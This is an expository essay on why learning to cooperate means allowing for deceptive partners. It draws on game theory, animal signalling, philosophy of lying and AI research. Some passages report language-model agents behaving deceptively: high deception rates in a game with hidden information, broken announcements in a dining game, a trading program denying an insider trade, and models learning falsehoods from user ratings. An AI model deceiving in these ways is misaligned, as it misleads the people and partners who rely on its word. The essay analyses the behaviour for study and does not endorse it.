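# Deception as a standing problem in cooperation: why learning to cooperate means allowing for partners who mislead

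## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Cooperation means acting so that all the parties can end up better off than if each acted alone. Deception, roughly, means causing another party to have the wrong information in a way that benefits the deceiver. It is a standing problem for cooperation because partners usually know different things and rarely want exactly the same things. Biologists, economists and philosophers have worked on the problem for decades, and AI researchers have taken it up more recently. A recurring argument in their work is that some partners will always have something to gain by misleading, so an agent (a person, animal, firm or program) that learns to cooperate has to learn to allow for deception.

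An entrepreneur wants to open a bakery, and an investor has money to put in. The entrepreneur knows how well the bread sold at the weekend market. The investor knows how much money is available and how long it can stay in the business before it must earn a profit. If they pooled what they know, they could tell whether the bakery is worth opening. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda for AI systems that cooperate, uses a simpler version of this case. Each side alone may be too uncertain to invest, so a venture that would have made money for both never starts. Sharing information would solve this if each could believe the other. But the entrepreneur does better if the investor thinks the bread sold out every week, and the investor may get a larger share of the business by sounding reluctant. Each therefore has a reason to check what the other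 says, even if neither is a crook.

### Two small games

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers a more exact way to state the problem. Each player chooses an action, and each combination of actions gives each player a payoff, a number that represents how good the outcome is for that player. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Two games recur in work on cooperation. The payoffs below are the ones Dafoe and colleagues use, with Row's payoff first in each cell.

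In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| Row defects | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Row does better by defecting whatever Column does, getting 1.5 rather than 1 if Column cooperates and 0 rather than −0.5 if Column defects. Column faces the same payoffs. So in the only equilibrium of a single round, both players defect and get 0, although both would prefer the 1 they would each get if both cooperated. Talking beforehand does not help, because a promise to cooperate doesn't change the payoffs.

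In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone:

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Row hunts stag | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| Row hunts hare | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

This game has an equilibrium in which both players hunt the stag and another in which both hunt hares. Both prefer the first, but hunting the stag is risky. A hunter who goes after it alone gets −1.2, so with these payoffs the stag is worth trying only if the partner is more than about 55% likely to join in.

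The two games differ in what a liar could gain. In the stag hunt, a Row who plans to hunt hares gets 0 whatever Column does, and so wins nothing by falsely announcing "stag". Column can take the announcement at face value, and once Column believes it, Row's best course is to carry it out. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who means to defect collects 1.5 if the partner cooperates and 0 if the partner defects. The whole of that difference is a reason to persuade the partner that cooperation is coming. (The stag hunt is only just safe from this. Change the table a little, so that a hare hunter catches more while the other is off chasing the stag, and a reason to lie comes back.)

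### Mixed motives and conditional cooperation

Dafoe and colleagues sort situations by how far the parties' interests agree. Pure common interest is at one extreme, where whatever is better for one party is better for the others too. Pure conflict, as in chess, is at the other. Mixed-motive situations, where interests partly agree and partly conflict, occupy the broad middle. The bakery is a mixed-motive case because both sides want a good bakery to open and a bad one not to, but they want opposite things when dividing the shares.

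Games of pure conflict, such as chess and poker, are rarer than their fame might suggest. If two players have two actions each, and we consider only how each player ranks the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. A third player makes pure conflict rarer still, because some pair will usually have a reason to combine, if only against the third. Dafoe and colleagues see this as good news, because it means that chances to cooperate are nearly everywhere. It also means that chances to mislead are common. Nobody has a reason to lie when interests align completely, and there is hardly ever a reason to listen in pure conflict, but when motives are mixed, a sender may have good reason to lie while the receiver still has good reason to listen.

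Players get out of a prisoner's dilemma mostly by playing it more than once. A player using the strategy called tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the partner did last. With the payoffs above, steady cooperation is the best reply to such a player as soon as the chance of a further round is at least one in three, because a defector gets 1.5 once and then does worse when the other player defects in return.

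Tit-for-tat is a form of conditional cooperation, which means cooperating only with partners who appear to cooperate, judging by their past acts, their reputation or signs of what they intend. The evolutionary case for it goes back to *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971), in which the biologist Robert Trivers showed how selection can work against a cheater who takes help and never returns it. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment by Krams and colleagues on flycatchers, small birds that attack owls to drive them off. Each of 32 pairs had earlier received help from one neighbouring pair but not from another. When there was an owl near each of these neighbours, 30 pairs attacked the one near the helpful pair, two stayed at the nest, and none helped the unhelpful pair.

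A flycatcher only needs to notice who turned up, but much other behaviour is harder to observe, so the important word in the definition is "appear". McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, point out that every form of conditional cooperation requires an agent to respond, directly or indirectly, to how its partner behaves. Yet almost all models of how conditional cooperation evolves assume that cooperators can assess their partners accurately and that cheats don't disguise themselves.

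### The argument in six steps

With these ideas in place the argument is short.

1. Each agent cooperates for its own benefit, or for the benefit of whoever it acts for.
2. Partners' interests overlap but seldom coincide.
3. So a partner can sometimes gain by misleading.
4. Conditional cooperation makes it valuable to seem cooperative, which adds to that gain.
5. Checking is costly and imperfect, so it does not put an end to misleading.
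6. So an agent that learns to cooperate must allow for partners who mislead.

Evolutionary biology, one of several literatures the argument draws on, supplied the idea that agents act for a benefit and will sometimes gain it by misleading others. Searcy and Nowicki (2005) recount in *The Evolution of Animal Communication* that early students of animal behaviour often assumed, without quite saying so, that selection favours whatever is good for the group or species. On that assumption, signals look like a cooperative exchange of reliable information. By the 1970s most biologists had come to think that selection works mainly on individuals. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs applied this view to signalling in a 1978 paper, *Animal signals*. They argued that if behaviour evolves because it benefits the individual performing it, then an animal signals to get the receiver to do something useful to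 the signaller, whether or not the receiver learns anything true. They accordingly defined communication as the sender influencing the receiver's sense organs so that the receiver's behaviour changes "to the advantage of the sender" (reproduced in Billings and Blumstein, 2018).

Receivers evolve too, and in a second paper, from 1984, Krebs and Dawkins treated signals as the joint product of manipulation by senders and "mindreading" by receivers. Where interests conflict, they expected an arms race in which senders signal more insistently and receivers develop more of what Hurd calls "sales resistance". Where interests agree, they expected signals to become quiet and take little effort to produce. They called these signals "conspiratorial whispers", and Noble takes up the phrase in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, in a model covering both cases. The arms race is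 one source of the claim that checking does not end misleading, because better detection gives senders a reason to become harder to detect.

None of this requires selfish motives, or any motives. A signal can evolve because it benefits the signaller, even if the signaller wants nothing. The benefit also doesn't have to go to the agent itself. Lawyers and diplomats act on behalf of other people, and software increasingly does too. In the experiment reported in *Trilemma* (2026), language-model agents act for different employees, and two of the agents compete for an outcome that only one employee can have. These two agents can have mixed motives without either having a stake of its own.

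The plainest source for the claim that interests seldom coincide is *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), a paper on how people guard against misinformation. Sperber and colleagues write that other people's interests often overlap with our own but "rarely coincide with ours exactly". They trace the gap to what each side wants from a message. The hearer wants something true and relevant, while the speaker wants to produce an effect on the hearer and does best to send whatever message is most likely to produce it, true or false. Often a true message works just as well and is easier to keep up. Step 3 says "sometimes" because misleading doesn't always benefit the speaker. Sperber and colleagues give teaching one's own children and coordinating a joint action as examples of situations where it doesn't.

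Step 4 goes back to Trivers. If selection acts against open cheats, hidden cheats can still succeed, and Trivers counted some forms of dishonesty and hypocrisy, along with trust and suspicion, among the adaptations that regulate reciprocity in humans. *The evolution of deception* describes the resulting strategy as one in which an agent appears cooperative to its target but is not. The least obvious part of the argument is that conditional cooperation, the standard remedy for cheating, also encourages this kind of deception.

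Dafoe and colleagues brought the problem into AI research, calling the incentive to deceive, and the risk that follows from it, "the fundamental problem" facing communication under mixed motives. They also complained that many of their field's best-known successes in training programs to deal with other agents had come in games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, while much work on cooperation assumed pure common interest. Neither setting gives a program much practice with a partner who is worth listening to but might be lying. They counted citations and found that around 10–15% of the references on multi-agent topics in machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics.

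### What follows, and how much

The weak form of the conclusion is that an agent must allow for a partner who might mislead it, and the strong form is that it should expect deceit. Dawkins and Krebs came close to the strong form in 1978, when they wrote, "If information is shared at all it is likely to be false information". They considered cooperation surprising and in need of special explanation.

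The six steps support only the weak form. They show that a partner can sometimes gain by misleading, but not how often. In the stag hunt, an agent can allow for quite a lot of bad faith and still do well by cooperating. Suppose a partner who promises to hunt the stag breaks that promise one time in five. Hunting the stag is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.56 on average, compared with 0 for hunting the hare.

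The strong form is also hard to defend as a general rule, because selection acts on receivers as well as senders. If most signals were false, receivers would do better to ignore them, and senders would then gain nothing by sending them. Since signals exist, receivers must on the whole benefit from them. Searcy and Nowicki call a signal "honest on average" if it is right often enough that receivers do better by attending to it than by ignoring it. Such a signal can still often be false. They also report the ethologist Robert Hinde's complaint that the cheerfully cooperative view Dawkins and Krebs attacked was a "straw man", and they grant that he had a point, at least about the quotation from Niko Tinbergen that made the older school look most naive.

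Agents with the same opportunity to deceive can also differ in how often they take it. *Four Bridges* (2026) reports a game for language-model agents in which one agent knows about a deadly room and the others do not. Among models placed in the informed agent's position, the share of runs with deceptive behavior ranged from 6% for one model to 100% for three others.

### Communication as cooperative by nature

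A rival tradition treats communication as a cooperative activity, and deception as something that arises later and depends on that cooperation. The philosopher Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, described conversations as "cooperative efforts" in which each speaker is expected to contribute what the shared purpose requires and, among other things, not to say what he believes to be false. Hearers rely on that expectation to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. The philosopher David Lewis showed how signals could get their meaning. As Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) explain in *Communication and Common Interest*, when sender and receiver have the same interests, the sender can use a different signal for each state of the world, the receiver can act on each signal accordingly, and neither has any reason to change. Lewis also held that a common language presupposes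 generally truthful speech. The psychologist Tomasello (2008), in *Origins of Human Cooperation*, adds evidence from infants. In one experiment, an adult was stapling papers and left the room, and a second adult moved the stapler to a shelf. When the first adult returned and looked around for it, most twelve-month-olds pointed to it, and they stopped once she had it. In a related study, apes pointed reliably to a tool only when the human would use it to fetch something for them. Children learn to lie some years later, and Tomasello argues that lying "could never get off the ground" if people did not already tend to trust one another's helpfulness.

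This is a good case against the strong conclusion, but it has less force against the weak one, because the order in which trust and lying appear does not determine whether lying benefits the liar once trust exists. If anything, a trusting audience makes lying more useful. Tomasello also reports that from around age three, children become choosier about whom they help and share with, having learned that people may take advantage of someone who always helps.

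The more serious disagreement is about which game people are playing. Tomasello holds that our ancestors faced a stag hunt, in which everyone prefers to collaborate and the difficulty is getting organised. If most human cooperation is like that, step 3 will seldom apply, because a false promise gains the liar little or nothing. Step 3 will apply often if much of human cooperation is closer to the prisoner's dilemma or the bakery. Many joint ventures are probably a mix. In Grice's example, two people mending a car together share an immediate aim, and each can rely on the other to pass the right tool. But their ultimate aims may conflict, since each may want the car mended "in order to drive off, leaving the other stranded".

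## What counts as misleading a partner

In Grice's example, the man who drives off in the mended car may never have said anything false. He may have let his partner assume that they would share the car, or he may have meant to share it and changed his mind when the engine started. His partner is stranded in both cases, but the second does not involve deception.

### Two traders and a shipment

Mara sells coffee and Tomas buys it. A shipment is waiting at the port, and rain has got into some of the sacks. Tomas can't inspect the coffee before he pays, so he relies on what Mara tells him.

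Suppose the warehouse sends Mara the report on a different shipment, so she tells Tomas the coffee is dry when it isn't. Tomas ends up with a false belief and a bad bargain, but Mara has only made an error. In *Deception*, Artiga and Paternotte (2017) treat distinguishing deception from error as the one requirement beyond dispute for any definition of deception.

If Mara knows about the wet sacks and doesn't mention them, she is withholding information, and specialists disagree about whether that counts as deception. Searcy and Nowicki left withholding out of their definition because the idea had mostly come up in cooperative situations, and animals that are fighting or choosing mates don't expect cooperation. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) adopts their definition for AI systems but includes withholding, because people do want cooperation from such systems.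 By that reasoning, Mara's silence is deceptive if she and Tomas have been partners for ten years, but perhaps not if they are strangers haggling on a quay.

She could also say, "An inspector passed this coffee on Monday," which is true but leaves out the rain that came on Tuesday. Misleading with true statements can be a deceiver's main method. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) report in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that a deceptive game character in their own research used misdirection rather than fabrication 95.8% of the time, so checking its statements for falsehoods would have caught very little of the deception.

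If Mara tells Tomas "the coffee is dry" while believing it is wet, she is lying. Lying depends on what the speaker asserts, and deception on what the hearer comes to believe, so either can happen without the other. If Tomas has already smelt the mould and doesn't believe her, Mara has lied without deceiving him. A tradition going back to Augustine holds that lying requires at least an intention to deceive. Most recent theorists have moved away from this view, and *Lying and Deception* argues that they were wrong to.

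Bluffing means misrepresenting the strength of one's position to an opponent who expects such moves. Mara might say she will ship the coffee elsewhere rather than take less than 90 a sack, when she would take 70. Tomas knows that sellers talk like this, which makes a bluff more acceptable than a lie about the sacks. But if he believes her, he still pays up to 20 more a sack than he had to.

Breaking a promise means acting differently from what one announced. Mara promises Tomas that she will load the coffee by Friday, and she doesn't. If she never meant to, she deceived him on the day she promised. If she meant it but a better offer arrived on Thursday, she broke her word without deceiving him. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases in experiments on language models by recording each agent's private plan before its public announcement. *Cheap Talk, Empty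 Promise* (2026), a companion paper by the same group, uses a simpler rule that counts any mismatch between announcement and act as a lie.

Finally, Mara may deceive herself. She wants the coffee to be fine, so she doesn't look closely at the sacks and persuades herself that a few days of sun will dry them. Then she sincerely tells Tomas that there is nothing to worry about. McNally and Jackson summarise Trivers's explanation of why such a habit might evolve. Deliberate deception takes mental effort, which produces signs such as nervousness. Someone who believes her own story shows fewer of them. She may also suffer less retribution if the truth comes out, because she appears to have acted by accident or in ignorance. Self-deception is hard to fit into a definition of deception, because Mara believes what she says, as she would if she had made an error, but her false belief isn't accidental.

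### Definitions that need no mind

Biologists want a definition of deception that covers animals whose thoughts nobody can examine. The primate researchers Byrne and Whiten defined tactical deception as an animal's use of acts from its normal repertoire in such a way that another individual "is likely to misinterpret what the acts signify", to the first animal's advantage. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* gives the example of a raven that seems to hide food in front of onlookers but keeps it in its beak. The raven may have learned only how onlookers behave, without any idea of what they believe.

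Searcy and Nowicki's definition is broader, since it doesn't require a normal repertoire. As Kenton and colleagues set it out, a signal is deceptive if

- a receiver registers it,
- the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if the signal meant a certain thing, and
- that thing isn't true.

Mara tells Tomas that wet coffee is dry, and she benefits when he pays the price of dry coffee. The definition doesn't depend on what Mara was thinking, so it also covers cases where she has deceived herself.

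These functional definitions use the sender's benefit to distinguish deception from error, but an honest mistake can also benefit the sender. Mara got a good price for bad coffee when the warehouse sent the wrong report, and that case meets all three conditions. One fix is to require that the sender benefit systematically. Artiga and Paternotte prefer to require that the behaviour have the *function* of misleading, meaning roughly that it persists because it misleads. They then drop the benefit and harm requirements, since people sometimes deceive others to help them.

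### Measuring how far a signal misleads

The philosopher Brian Skyrms approached the matter through information theory. A signal carries information about a state of the world if it changes the probability of that state. The amount of information that signal m carries about state q is

I(m, q) = log₂ ( P(q given m) / P(q) ).

A signal misinforms if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A signal that misinforms is deceptive if signals of its type systematically benefit the sender and harm the receiver.

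Suppose one coffee shipment in five is damp, and sellers call all their dry coffee and half their damp coffee "dry". They then call nine of every ten shipments "dry", and one of those nine is damp. Hearing "dry" therefore lowers the probability of damp coffee from 1/5 to 1/9. If this coffee is damp, the signal has moved Tomas away from the truth, by log₂(5/9), or about −0.85 bits. This assumes he knows how often sellers call damp coffee "dry". If he trusts them completely, the signal moves him further. If sellers called every shipment "dry", the word would change no probabilities and would mislead nobody who knew their habits.

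Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, object that this counts too many cases as deception. In one of Skyrms's examples, retold here with the traders, the shipment holds one of three kinds of coffee. For two of the kinds, Tomas would place an order worth 10 to him and 2 to Mara if he knew exactly which he was getting. If Mara says only that it is one of those two, he places an all-purpose order worth 8 to him and 10 to her. Skyrms calls this deception because her message raises the probability of a kind of coffee that isn't there. Shea and colleagues call it strategic withholding, because what Mara said is true and Tomas does better with her message than he would with none.

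They instead ask what keeps a signal in use. They look for the state of the world in which sending the signal, and responding to it as receivers do, leaves both sides better off than having no signals at all. The signal means that this state holds, so it is false if someone sends it in any other state. Deception occurs when a false signal gets the receiver to act in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. If the receiver doesn't act that way, the deception was only attempted. This seems closer to what people ordinarily mean by deception, though it is less simple than Skyrms's measure.

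### Intent and the causal diagram

Neither approach refers to what the sender is trying to do. Ward, Toni and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, define deception for AI systems in a way that does. As Starace and colleagues report it, Mara deceives Tomas about whether the coffee is dry if

1. she intentionally causes his decision,
2. he believes that the coffee is dry, and it isn't, and
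3. she does not believe that it is dry.

Mara can mislead without lying, so her remark about the inspector counts. The third condition excludes mistakes and cases where she has fully deceived herself. It doesn't require her to believe the coffee is wet, because a seller who says "dry" without having checked or formed any opinion also meets it.

The word "intentionally" also needs a definition. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) says that an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good, provided that action were guaranteed to bring the outcome about. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the money were coming anyway. He would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he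 does not intend to destroy the car. Similarly, Mara intends Tomas's payment, because the truth would have served her just as well if he were certain to pay full price.

The 2023 paper states its definition using structural causal games, which are diagrams of who decides what and what depends on it. In the one-agent diagrams of the 2024 paper, a circle stands for something left to chance, a square for a decision and a diamond for a payoff. Solid arrows show what influences what, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the decision-maker knows. A diagram of two traders has one circle, for the state of the coffee. A dotted arrow runs from the circle to Mara's square, her choice of what to say, and another runs from her square to Tomas's, his choice of what to pay. No arrow runs from the circle to Tomas's square, because he can't inspect the coffee. Solid arrows run from his square to both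 traders' diamonds, and from the circle to his diamond only.

Mara can intend Tomas's decision only if a path of arrows runs from her decision (her square), through his, to her payoff (her diamond). If she earned a fixed wage whatever he paid, no arrow would run from his decision to her payoff, so she could not intend his decision. Ward and colleagues prove this for models with one decision-maker. They also show that a path makes intent possible but does not guarantee it.

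An observer can judge both belief and intent from behaviour. Starace and colleagues treat an algorithm as not believing a claim if it would behave differently were the claim true. To test whether an agent intends an outcome, an observer can bring about that outcome in advance and watch whether the agent changes course. Ward and colleagues apply this test to a program trained on a video game in which the goal is to collect a coin. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it kept heading for the far end of the level, which showed that it did not intend to collect the coin.

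However, the test can give the wrong result. GPT-4, an older language model, translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that the model translated the text to teach the user. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look dangerous.

### Four hard cases

| Case | Functional | Informational | Intentional |
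|---|---|---|---|
| Firefly that copies another species' mating signal | Yes | Yes | No, on the usual view of intent |
| Low-quality male who sends the high-quality signal | Yes, if a female accepts him | It misinforms, but the average benefit is zero | No |
| Diner who announces the expensive dish and orders the cheap one | Only if the announcement changes what others do | No, once others know the pattern | Only if the aim was to influence others |
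| Program that learned falsehoods through reward | Only if the listener's response brings the reward | Only if misleading pays systematically | Only if it chooses them because they mislead |

Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the flashes with which *Photinus* females answer males, and eat the males that fly down to them. Artiga and Paternotte use the case against intentional definitions of deception, because the *Photuris* female is clearly deceiving the male and surely has no intentions or beliefs. A purely behavioural test might still count her as intending to deceive if she stopped flashing once a male was within reach. Ward and colleagues grant that, under such a test, a very broad range of systems may count as having intent. She may not meet Byrne and Whiten's definition either, because the flash comes from another species' repertoire rather than her own.

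The low-quality male comes from a model by Shea and colleagues. A female gets 2 from mating with a high-quality male, 0 from mating with a low-quality one and 1 from refusing. A male gets 2 if she accepts and 1 if she refuses. A high-quality male loses ¼ by sending a showy signal, and a low-quality male loses ½. The model has a partially honest equilibrium, in which signals carry some information although some are false. All the high-quality males and a third of the low-quality ones send the signal, and females accept half of the males who send it. On Shea and colleagues' account, the signal means that the sender is of high quality, because both sides gain from it only when he is. A low-quality male who sends it and gets accepted has therefore deceived the female, even though half of the males who send it are of low quality.

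The benefit is harder to define. A low-quality male who signals gets a net payoff of 1.5 if the female accepts him and 0.5 if she refuses. The average is 1, the same as he would get without signalling. Any definition that requires an average net benefit would therefore exclude this case. Shea and colleagues avoid the problem by judging each occasion separately.

In the restaurant case, five diners split the bill equally. The expensive dish is worth 10 to whoever eats it and costs 8, while the cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Each diner does better with the expensive dish whatever the others order, but they get 2 each if all order it and 3 each if all order the cheap one. In *When Agents Lie*, a group of agents running on the Llama model usually announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99 each. Everyone gained, but only because they all ordered the cheap dish.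 If one diner switched to it while the others kept ordering the expensive one, that diner would lose 3.80 and each of the others would gain 1.20.

Announcing one dish and ordering another counts as a lie under the rule in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, and the agents had usually planned to do it. But it's hard to find anyone they deceived. A diner who wants the best payoff orders the expensive dish whatever anyone announces, so the announcements gave the others no reason to order the cheap one. An agent that nearly always announces the same thing also tells its partners almost nothing. Counting broken announcements can therefore overstate how much deception there is.

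The program that learned to output falsehoods could have done so in at least two ways. Customers may have rated its answers and given soothing falsehoods high ratings, or the answer key used in training may have contained mistakes. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, only the program trained on ratings deceives, because its reward comes from the listener's response. Learning from that reward is not enough to show intent. *Catch me if you can*, a study of mice, describes a four-level scale by the behavioural scientist Robert Mitchell, which places deceptive behaviour learned through reward at the third level, below behaviour meant to deceive.

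Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, proposes a way to look for evidence that a program misleads because it benefits from doing so. A program that trades shares on inside information can protect its gains by denying the trade, but it would gain nothing by admitting a trade it never made. If it favours only the profitable falsehood, that is evidence that the advantage of misleading plays a part in its choice. Output alone can't settle the matter, because a program that used two coin flips to decide whether to trade and whether to admit it would make a trade and deny it a quarter of the time. Even a program that favours only the profitable falsehood may be following someone else's strategy, like a person reading out a misleading script.

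### Which step needs which definition

No definition of deception is needed to claim that agents cooperate for some benefit and that their interests rarely coincide. The next two steps are that partners sometimes gain by misleading and that conditional cooperation adds to this gain. These steps require only the functional definition of deception. As McNally and Jackson point out, selection can preserve a behaviour that makes a cheat look cooperative even if the cheat has no beliefs about the behaviour's effects.

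The informational definition is the most useful one for the last two steps, which concern the receiver. If Tomas knows that one in nine shipments Mara describes as dry is damp, he can offer a lower price or pay for an inspection. He doesn't have to decide whether Mara is lying, foolish or self-deceived, because damp coffee costs him the same in every case.

Intent matters for blame, since Tomas would reasonably treat Mara's lie as worse than her mistake. It also matters for some remedies. A fine for deliberate lies deters a seller who is considering whether to lie, but not one who has convinced herself that the coffee is dry. A fine for any false statement would give her a reason to open the sacks. With programs, the functional definition is enough for one important remedy, which is to change what benefits the system. Kenton and colleagues point out that designers can do this even though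 they may never eliminate every error. But if a person wrote the deceptive strategy into the program's instructions, changing the program's rewards may leave the real deceiver free to try again with another program.

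## When a partner's message can be believed

Tomas has only Mara's word that the coffee is dry. Economists call messages like hers cheap talk, meaning that they are free to send and bind nobody. A conflict of interest usually makes such a message less informative, but not worthless. If buyers had to ignore cheap talk from every seller who would profit by lying, talk would be useless in nearly every mixed-motive situation. In simple cases, game theorists can work out how much information a message still carries despite the conflict.

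### Promising to hunt the stag

Some messages are easy to believe even though sending them has no direct effect on payoffs. In the two games described earlier, a liar gains nothing from a false "I will hunt stag" but can gain a lot from a false "I will cooperate". Crawford (2017), in *Non-Equilibrium Strategic Thinking and the Role of Abstract or Natural-Language Communication*, distinguishes these cases with two terms. A message about one's plans is self-committing if a sender who expects the partner to believe it does best to carry it out. It is self-signalling if the sender wants the partner to believe it only when it is true. With the earlier payoffs, "I will hunt stag" meets both conditions and "I will cooperate" meets neither.

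In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann built an objection on a version of the stag hunt in which a false "stag" does pay:

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Row hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Row hunts hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A hare hunter now gets 8 if the partner hunts the stag and 7 if both hunt hares. So Row wants Column to hunt the stag whatever Row plans to do, and will say "stag" either way. The message is therefore no longer self-signalling, though it is still self-committing. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt the stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

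In Aumann's game, though, a hunter who promises to hunt the stag does better to lie only if she doubts that her partner will come. If she is certain that the partner believes her, she gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it. With these payoffs, the stag is worth hunting only if the partner is more than 7/8 likely to join in. A hunter who is 80% sure expects 7.2 from the stag and 7.8 from the hares, so she breaks her word out of caution. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a defector gains most when the partner believes the lie.

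In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested Aumann's objection on students in Barcelona, who played for money over ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners. One player in each pair marked a written message, and then both players chose. In three versions of Aumann's game, 315 of 330 messages announced the stag. The sender then chose the stag 94% of the time, and so did the partner. Without messages, players chose it only 35% of the time. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma to see whether students simply felt bound by what they had written, and found that they didn't. Senders promised to cooperate 71 times out of 90 but did so only seven times, and their partners cooperated in only six of the 71 cases.

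The order of speaking and choosing also mattered, as the economist Joseph Farrell had suggested it might. When senders had to choose before writing the message, only 57% of the "stag" messages were true. Results also differed widely between groups. In one, both players hunted the stag after every such message, while in another, only three of the 46 choices that followed such a message were for the stag. Sending the message first can still lead a player to choose the stag, but a player who has already chosen hares only has a reason to hide that choice.

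Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had found messages less reliable, which they read as support for Aumann. Both players in their experiment sent messages. They announced the stag 81% of the time but hunted it 42% of the time, compared with 19% when they couldn't communicate. Charness then used the same payoffs in Barcelona but let only one player send a message, and 89% of senders kept their word. So the payoffs alone don't explain the difference. Two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, or the two groups of students may have expected different things of each other.

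Even in the less favourable experiment, messages more than doubled how often players hunted stags, which is hard to reconcile with the view that messages convey nothing. Crawford's explanation is that Aumann's argument assumes the players already have a particular outcome in mind, when their difficulty is that neither knows what the other will do. Few people in that position would assume that a message will have no influence.

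### A vocabulary that shrinks as interests diverge

Mara's case differs from the hunters' because she knows something about the coffee that Tomas doesn't. The standard model for this comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In the traders' version, the quality of a shipment, ω, can be any number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Mara sees ω and sends a free message, and Tomas then chooses the size of his order, a. His best order equals the quality, and he loses (a − ω)² if he misses it. Mara would like an order that is larger by a fixed amount b, her bias, so she loses (a − ω − b)².

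Suppose b is 0.1. If Tomas took an exact figure at face value, Mara would report 0.6 for a shipment of quality 0.5. If he learned to subtract 0.1, she would add 0.2. No exact code can last, because Mara always has a reason to exaggerate by more than Tomas subtracts.

A cruder code can last, such as one in which Mara says only "ordinary" or "fine". At first she calls a shipment fine if its quality is above 0.5, and Tomas orders the average for each word, which is 0.25 or 0.75. But if the quality is 0.45, Mara wants an order of 0.55, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so she has a reason to say "fine". The same is true for anything above 0.4. When Tomas notices, he lowers his orders to 0.2 and 0.7, and she then says "fine" for anything above 0.35. The cutoff keeps falling by smaller and smaller steps until it reaches 0.3, where Tomas orders 0.15 or 0.65. For a shipment of exactly 0.3, Mara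 wants an order of 0.4, and both orders miss that by 0.25. She prefers the smaller order for anything worse and the larger one for anything better, so she no longer has a reason to use the wrong word.

The same reasoning works for any number of messages. At each cut, Mara must be indifferent between the two neighbouring orders, which makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N intervals, their lengths have to add up to 1, so the lowest has length

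(1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N.

That has to be positive, so a system of N messages exists only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. At b = 0.1 the left-hand side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so Mara and Tomas can use at most two. At b = 0.25 it is already 1 for two messages, so no information gets through. In the story above, the cut would halve at every step until "fine" covered everything. *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) gives the position of the i-th cut directly as i/N + 2bi(i − N), which is again 0.3 for the single cut at b = 0.1.

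Tomas's average loss without any message is 1/12. The table shows how much of that loss the best available code removes.

| Mara's bias b | Most messages possible | Share of Tomas's loss removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

At b = 0.1, a choice of just two messages still helps Tomas a lot, even though he knows the seller is biased. Mara never tells him anything false, but the conflict of interest makes her vague, especially about good news. With seven messages at b = 0.01, the message for the worst coffee covers about 2% of the range and the message for the best covers 26%. This vagueness hurts Mara too. Her average loss at b = 0.1 is about 0.041, and it would be only 0.01 if she could bind herself to report the exact figure.

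Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender reveals only an interval in equilibrium under much more general conditions than evenly spread quality and squared losses. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found and repaired mistakes in part of the proof, and the theorem stands. The model doesn't guarantee that two traders will find the best code. There is always another equilibrium in which Tomas ignores everything Mara says and she, knowing that, says anything.

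In laboratory experiments, people convey less as interests diverge, as Crawford and Sobel's model implies, but they consistently exaggerate and still convey more than the most informative of these equilibria predicts. Both habits persisted in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, where senders could write freely instead of only picking a number, so the numeric format alone does not explain them. Text messages also improved the results overall, with senders gaining more than receivers.

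Language models show the same pattern more clearly. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the sender's role and told them the state and the bias. The models almost always announced the state plus their own bias. At a bias of b = 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Anyone who knows the bias can subtract it, so these messages reveal nearly everything about the state. On a scale where 1 means full information, the messages scored 0.82 at b = 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the best equilibrium code. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

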